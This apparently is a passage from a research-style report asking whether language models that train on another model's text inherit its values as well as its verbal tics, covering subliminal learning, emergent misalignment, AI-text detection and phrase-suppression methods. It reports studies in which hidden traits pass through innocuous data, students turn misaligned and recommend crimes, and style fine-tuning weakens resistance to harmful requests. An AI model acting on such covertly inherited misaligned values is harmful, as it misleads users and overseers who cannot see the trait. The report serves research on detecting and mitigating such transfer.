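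The effect varied widely. A control Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for one trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump. Gemma 3 4B changed less, and Ministral 8B hardly changed at all. Preferences transmitted less through chess moves than through numbers. Some animals became less popular after training, including elephants, dogs and tigers in Qwen.

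Ministral may have failed to pick up its teacher's preferences partly because of how it was trained. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number lists most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The search also worked on datasets that had failed to change the student, and some students acquired the preference once the researchers altered the training. A student's lack of its teacher's values is therefore poor evidence that the teacher's text didn't carry them.

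#### Whether the models have to be related

Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared starting point is necessary by varying one factor at a time. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models with versions that differ in initial parameters and training data. In each run, a teacher model with a favourite animal wrote numbers and a student model trained on them. The researchers then compared how likely the student and a set of control students were to name that animal. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name it than every control, and the median gain among those runs.

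| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
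| OLMo, different initial parameters and corpus | 37 | 2.5 |

In every row, students beat all the controls far more often than expected by chance. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, corpus, size or architecture. But it was many times stronger between related models, and the last column overstates it for unrelated pairs because it leaves out the runs that failed. In Pythia, the best cross-model results often came after training so long that the students became worse at language in general. The models were also small and had no post-training, and the traits they learned were mostly preferences for animals.

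Larger models show a similar gap between students that share the teacher's base model and students that don't. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both trained on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in a thousand. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested letter counting. In one set-up, training on the teacher's answers to other prompts raised the accuracy of students built on the teacher's own model from about 27% to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control, though ordinary training on the task brought it to 80.9%.

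Unrelated models share more when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text, and at each point the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, sometimes more strongly than from a teacher of the same kind as the student. Much of the transfer disappeared when they deleted animal names from the probabilities, so the preference was less hidden than in the number lists. A developer can use this method to distill its own models, but a company copying a rival rarely can, because it sees only the rival's answers.

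Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a November post by draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), describes training models on normal-looking answers to open-ended questions, written by a model from another family. The students became more positive about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan, depending on the teacher. This is less mysterious than the transfer of a preference for owls through numbers, because open-ended answers can carry faint associations that any model can learn. It is also closer to what developers do when they train on a rival's answers.

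### Four possible outcomes

A model trained on another model's text may acquire that model's style, its values, both, or neither. There is some evidence for each outcome, but few experiments have measured both style and values in the same student model.

Style and values passed together from ChatGPT to other models, as far as they were measured, in an early study by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned older open models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT's answers from public collections. With more of this data, the models' style came closer to ChatGPT's and their output became less toxic. But toxicity is a crude measure of values, and polite answers written by people might have lowered it as much. ChatGPT's caution was also plainly visible in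 its answers rather than hidden.

Subliminal learning sometimes changes how a model answers as well as what it prefers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes students that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for a favourite animal. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen followed the instruction to name one animal in about 99% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by an animal-loving model, it did so in only about half, and the rest included answers that expressed the preference in another form. After training on numbers from a politician-loving model, Qwen also became less likely to refuse to name a politician, so a narrow preference had loosened a general restriction.

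Student models can also copy a teacher's style and little else. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers from Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, because they had its structure and confidence. But the models had not improved on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and some had got worse. These tests measured ability rather than values, but the results show that a model can acquire another's style without acquiring what produced it.

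*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares three teachers that each trained a copy of the same very small Qwen model with the same procedure. Good writing came from the teacher that specialised in reasoning, and variety in the labels that students gave to articles came from the largest teacher. The evidence was weakest for keeping to one's sources, the trait closest to honesty in the experiment. Students of the teacher that kept most closely to its sources seemed to keep closer to theirs as well, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.19).

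Learning a style can damage the values a student already has. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instructions in the style of lists or poems, then testing how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The fine-tuning made the model less safe, although no teacher had passed on its own values. Adding 50 examples of safe behaviour fully preserved the model's safety only if they matched the style of the rest of the training data.

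The number experiments show most directly that values can pass without any visible style, since the data contained no prose to copy. The misaligned students recommended crimes after training on integers or correct arithmetic. But Cloud and colleagues did not measure whether the students' prose had moved towards the teacher's, and the pirate results suggest that it could have. One of the few tests of both kinds of trait together involves pictures, so it is only an analogy. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often, but the student's colour and style did not carry over.

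Text can also pass on values that its author does not have. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cut their models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9% by adding model-written documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining corpus. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The later model learned from the characters in the documents, whatever the values of the model that wrote them. If a well-behaved chatbot wrote many stories about treacherous machines, a model trained on them could therefore pick up the chatbot's vocabulary and the machines' values.

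In some experiments, Ministral did not pick up its teachers' preferred politicians, and Nemotron did not pick up its teacher's skill at counting. Style doesn't always spread either. Llama 3.2's base model, whose training data ended a year after ChatGPT's release, used almost none of the marker words. Researchers haven't tested whether it took on any of ChatGPT's values, so it is clear evidence only about style.

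### Whether style and values rise together

Style is a good proxy for values only if students that inherit more of a teacher's tics also tend to inherit more of its values. An experiment in which both traits pass to a student isn't enough to show this. The imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues comes closest to measuring it, and found that style and toxicity both moved towards ChatGPT's as the amount of data grew. Tice and colleagues varied the amount of text but measured only alignment. No one appears to have published an experiment that counts a teacher's tics and tests for an unusual value in the same students, using several different amounts of training data.

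Such an experiment would be affordable. A laboratory could make three teachers from one open model, the first with an arbitrary tic, such as comparing things to lighthouses, the second with an unusual value, such as a willingness to mislead customers to close a sale, and the third with both. Each teacher would answer the same 10,000 everyday questions, and the researchers would delete any answer that touched on selling or deception. They would then mix the remaining answers with the untreated model's answers so that 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% came from the treated teacher. Two sets of students would train on each mixture, one made of copies of the teachers' original model and the other from an unrelated model family. With five random starts for each combination, the experiment would take 120 training runs, plus ten controls.

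The researchers would count lighthouses per 10,000 words and test the value by having the models choose between two actions. Written answers would be a poor test because a judge model might mistake a warm or polished style for good character. The key comparison is between the two families. Existing evidence suggests that lighthouse mentions would increase with dose in both, while the value would strengthen mainly in the related students. If so, two students could mention lighthouses equally often even though one held the value strongly and the other barely held it. An observer could not infer the value from the lighthouse count without knowing how the models were related.

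### The case for the proxy and the case against

The best argument for treating inherited style as a sign of inherited values is that the same text carries both. Neither the training loss nor Cloud and colleagues' theorem distinguishes a phrase from an attitude. A model may also learn both as traits of the same character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out this explanation for why some models turn hostile after training on insecure code: such code fits a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training shifts the model towards that character.

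Measurements inside models support this. In Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that largely controlled whether it behaved badly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar effect in an untouched Qwen model. Adding a particular set of directions to its activations produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time as they were added more strongly, and blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Harmful fine-tuning also changes tone. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), it strengthened features for sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for empathetic language and refusal.

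All of these experiments used harmful training data, and the character behind that data is easy to guess from its tone. Inheriting a helpful assistant's style reveals much less about a model's values, because characters with very different values could all be courteous, write bulleted lists and say "underscore".

The best argument against treating inherited style as a sign of inherited values is that the two can spread in different ways. Style is visible in the text, so any model can copy it, and a Qwen student learned to write like Llama even though the two models are unrelated. Traits that leave no visible mark in the text pass strongly between related models and weakly, or not at all, between unrelated ones. Any student can learn an attitude that the text states openly, but what it learns depends on the subjects the text covers. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's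 general conversations did not improve a student's factual knowledge, while training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions improved it a great deal. Values may well depend on subject matter in the same way. If a company collects a rival model's answers about code, nearly all of them will contain the rival's phrasing, but very few will show its politics.

Later training can also separate style from values. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. A developer could overwrite an inherited value with similarly little training and leave the teacher model's characteristic phrases in place, since nobody would be training against them.

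Shared style is therefore most credible as a sign of shared values within one developer's family of models. A rare tic shared by two of those models is good evidence that the developer reused old answers in training, and a new version built on its predecessor's parameters can also pick up hidden traits from them. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5 shares its base model with GPT-5.4. If it does, the goblin references were a reason to test GPT-5.5 for other traits of the Nerdy persona. The dry wit detected in Kimi K3 is a weaker sign of inherited values, even if it came from Claude, because Moonshot's model would have learned the attitudes that the collected answers openly expressed and probably much less of any they did not.

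## Removing the style and what that hides

Users complain about chatbot phrases, so developers try to remove them. How much else they remove depends on the method. Leaving documents written by chatbots out of the training data removes the attitudes they express as well as their vocabulary, but training a finished model to write "tapestry" less often may change little besides its use of that word.

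### Screening text before training

A developer can try to find chatbot text in a corpus before any model trains on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for batches of documents whose origin nobody knows. It ignores marker words and combines three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences thin out from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Model-written text tends to have fewer rare sequences, and the small models tend to agree about it more. The score is

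score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f holds the batch's three statistics, μ their averages in text from before chatbots, and Σ how they vary together in that text. A high score means that the batch is unusual by the standards of clean text.

The developer then picks a threshold that should flag only a small share of clean text, such as 5%. When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold with the same 15 documents that supplied the averages, they wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical texts. With a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the false-alarm rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six kinds of text, although for news it rose from zero. But most of the clean texts came from templates, and the tests included no writing by non-native speakers, whom false alarms would particularly harm.

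In a test on four small generators, the score ranked a generated document above a clean one in 82% to 96% of pairs. Each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters, so its prose was far cruder than a current chatbot's. On corpora padded with repetitive templates, vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the full score did. The team expects the other two statistics to matter more for fluent text but has not shown it.

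Even a filter that scored the chatbot page higher in 90% of chatbot-human pairs would miss many chatbot pages. If scores followed a bell curve for both kinds of text, a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of human pages would catch about 57% of chatbot pages. In a crawl where 24% of pages contained chatbot text, about 13% of the remaining pages would still contain it after filtering. A stricter threshold would catch more but also discard more human writing. In a small pruning test, removing 75% of the batches also deleted two or three of the eight facts the model was meant to learn.

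### Language models as filters

A developer could instead ask a language model who wrote each text. In Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries, before and after post-training. Laubrock measured their sensitivity as

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the share of pairs in which the model rates the AI text as more AI-like than the human one, and z converts that share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means that the model ranks the texts backwards.

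A simple classifier that counted words separated the newspaper passages almost perfectly. Qwen3 8B after post-training had a d′ of −1.01 on them, meaning it rated the AI passage as more AI-like in only about 24% of pairs. Across all models and kinds of text, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still tell the texts apart, so the models had the information but did not use it properly in their answers.

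When judging the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But the AI messages, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the style of a private group chat, relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models have an outdated picture of AI prose as formal and elaborate, which fits earlier assistants and is common in texts about AI. If so, the models resemble people who memorised "delve" as a sign of AI. The study did not test this explanation, and one model, OLMo 2, did not follow the pattern.

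Labelled examples helped only with similar kinds of text. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, and d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, because some features that indicate AI authorship in news articles indicate human authorship in chat messages. A developer who used such a model to clean a mixed web crawl could discard human text and keep chatbot text.

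The largest models do much better, at least on longer English texts. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample that also included human ideas in AI prose, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 83% and 71%. The hardest texts were those that a model had written or polished from a person's ideas, and even Claude Fable 5.2 identified only 81% of them as AI prose.

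Screening a whole crawl with the best models would be expensive. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 per 1,000 documents, or about $27 million for a billion pages. Developers would be tempted to use small models, the kind Laubrock found unreliable.

Developers also use models to select text for quality, which can raise the share of chatbot text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored stories without being told who had written them. It strongly favoured stories by language models, and its scores differed substantially from those of human raters. This bias may come from a preference for predictable stories, though post-training does not seem to create that preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own stories more predictable but hardly changes which stories the model prefers as a judge.

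### Removing phrases from a model's output

During training, a developer can drop the reward that favours a phrase or filter out examples that contain it, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. When the cause is unknown, the simplest remedy is to instruct the finished model to avoid the phrase. Such instructions are unreliable and can backfire. They also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the phrase can return when someone removes the instruction.

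*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2026) offers two stronger tools, one for use at output and one for training. Both start from a profile of the model, which writes 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts. The software then divides the frequency of each word and phrase in those pieces by its frequency in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The most overused words and phrases become the ban list.

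#### The backtracking sampler

A sampler is the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. The Antislop sampler lets the model write until a banned phrase is complete, goes back to the phrase's first token, and lowers that token's probability:

p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)

where s, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the ban is. It then picks again from the plausible candidates. Waiting for the whole phrase matters because a cruder ban on "catatonic" would block its first token, "cat", and with it every other word that starts with that token.

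A mild ban still allows a word the text needs. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With s at 0.2, "tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "mural". The sampler excludes "mural" as implausible and keeps "tapestry".

At full strength, the sampler removed all the banned phrases in the main test and, in a separate trial, all sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y". But backtracking so often cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

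#### Training the ban into the model

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Ordinary preference training compares two whole answers, so it can change anything that differs between them. FTPO compares single tokens at the point where a banned phrase would start. If the model was about to write "Elara", the preferred tokens might be "Nadia" and "Freya", which the sampler had found plausible there. For each preferred token, training reduces

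log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the preferred token's score minus the rejected token's, and m is the margin by which the preferred token should win. The score, or logit, is the number that the model converts into a probability. The pressure fades as Δ grows and stops when it reaches m. Two penalties limit side effects: a loose one on the tokens in the comparison and a strict one on the rest of the vocabulary.

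The team also trained Gemma on the same token pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that has no such stopping point. The table compares the results. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and training | Banned phrases | Reduction in their use (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untreated | none | n/a | 59.0 | 88.8 | 67.8 |
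| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4 | 59.2 | 88.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 2,000 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 8,000 | 81.4 | 57.1 | 86.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untreated | none | n/a | 80.1 | 92.9 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO | 1,000 | 66.4 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 63.2 |

The paper's advertised 90% reduction holds for Gemma with up to 4,000 phrases and for Mistral Small, but the reduction for Llama was only 66%. Benchmark scores mostly stayed within about a point of the untreated model's, though Gemma lost three points on MMLU with the shortest list. The writing scores came from GPT-5, and model judges may favour model prose. The team calls for human raters to repeat the scoring.

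Removing one set of phrases can also lead a model to overuse another. GPT-6 Sol, for example, wrote "X, not Y" more often when its revisions cut "rather than". The software profiles the model again after the first ban to catch newly overused phrases.

### What a low count shows after suppression

Once developers train known tics away, a model without them may still have inherited a great deal. The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much evidence this destroys. An observer put the chance of inheritance at 0.3, a student picked up its teacher's rare tic nine times in ten, and 2% of unrelated models had the tic anyway. Without suppression, finding no tic would lower the observer's estimate to 0.04. Now suppose that developers remove the tic from nine in ten of the models that have it. The share of inheriting models without the tic rises from 10% to 91%, and

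P(I | no tic) = (0.91 × 0.3) / (0.91 × 0.3 + 0.998 × 0.7) ≈ 0.28

After suppression, not finding the tic hardly changes the estimate, because only 9% of the inheriting models would still show it, compared with 90% before. Finding the tic is still strong evidence (0.95), because suppression makes it rarer by the same factor in both groups.

Partial suppression hides mild tics better than extreme ones. If every phrase became 90% rarer, Gemma would still write "Elara" more than 8,000 times as often as people do. But some models use "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do, and the same reduction would take them below the human rate.

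After FTPO, Gemma's list of overused expressions resembled those of human authors more closely than any other tested model's did. But the team had trained only the last five layers and the output layer, and had designed the method to change as little else as possible. Any attitudes Gemma had learned from older chatbots were probably intact, although nobody tested them. A family tree based on overused words, like the one Paech drew for DeepSeek, would now put Gemma in the wrong place, because its earlier training history had not changed.

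Developers can avoid this loss by counting a model's verbal tics before suppressing them and keeping a copy of the unmodified model. Outsiders usually see only the modified version.

### How much hidden transfer remains

Subliminal learning needs a different remedy, because there is no phrase to ban. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), the proposed remedy is "liminal training", which holds the student close to its original behaviour early in fine-tuning and then releases it:

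loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL(original ‖ student)

The KL term measures how far the student's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ stays at 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

The researchers tested five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted a copy of each model to love a particular animal, had it write number lists or worked solutions to math problems, and trained the original model on that output. Over the course of training, they measured the average probability that the model being trained would begin its answer with the animal's name when asked about its preferences.

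| Training data | Gain from ordinary fine-tuning (percentage points) | Gain from liminal training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, average of five models | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Worked solutions, average of five models | 3.32 | 0.85 |
| Worked solutions, Gemma 3 4B | 13.32 | 4.14 |

About 7% of the average gain remained with number lists and 26% with worked solutions. In Gemma, which had gained the most, 31% remained. The students still learned mathematics almost as well on average, though Llama 3 8B's improvement was seven points smaller.

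Other remedies did worse. Freezing some of the model's layers only partly reduced transfer, and the model lost more mathematical skill as the team froze more layers. Early stopping did not prevent transfer. Paraphrasing also failed in many cases, but the team had reworded only the prompts, not the teacher's answers. They cite work by Gisler and colleagues in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrases of the training text.

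Liminal training removed a visible style more thoroughly than it removed a hidden preference. GPT-4.1 nano solved mathematics problems in French, and a small Qwen model trained on the solutions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. With liminal training, it did so 5.5% of the time, the same as before any fine-tuning. Its mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The style and preference experiments used different teachers and traits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a developer could remove a teacher's style completely and still leave some of a hidden preference.

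The remaining preferences, for animals, matter little in themselves. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment, but it did not transfer reliably in these models, so they could not test whether the method would block a harmful value.

### Tracking inheritance without the known tics

#### Classifiers on whole texts

A classifier that uses the whole text should be harder to defeat than a list of phrases, because it draws on many small differences. Sun and colleagues' classifier worked even when the words were shuffled. But nobody has checked whether such a classifier would still recognise Gemma after FTPO, and Paech and colleagues leave tests of AI-text detection to future work. Running one on Gemma's output before and after FTPO would show how much of its style remains.

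Classifiers go out of date, and they can also fail on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In Laubrock's study, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations for newspaper passages ranked chat messages backwards. A researcher who compares models should therefore train and test the classifier on the same genre. Large models used as detectors have the advantage of listing the features behind each verdict, with quotations, so a researcher can check whether those features are rare enough to be evidence of inheritance.

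#### Function-word rates

Function words such as "the", "of" and "is" are hard to suppress because a model needs them in almost every sentence, and users rarely notice how often they appear. The differences between models are small, so measuring them takes more text. Distinguishing a rate of 5.0% from one of 4.5% by four standard errors takes about 61,000 words from each model, or more if the words cluster by topic. Anyone who can query both models can easily collect that much.

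If two models use one function word at the same rate, that is only weak evidence of inheritance. Researchers would need to compare dozens of function words together and check how often models with no known connection match equally well. Preference training can also shift these rates unintentionally, so a mismatch does not rule out inheritance.

#### Tics kept out of public lists

If researchers keep a list of rare tics secret, developers can't look them up and remove them, but others can't check results that rest on the list. Before testing any models, researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from its contents. When they later released the list, anyone could confirm that they had not altered it, though developers could then start removing those tics.

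Keeping a list of tics secret offers less protection against Antislop, which would find many of the same tics by profiling the developer's own model. But it finds only tics that appear in the kind of writing the developer samples. The published tests used creative writing, so tics in emails or technical explanations would be more likely to survive.
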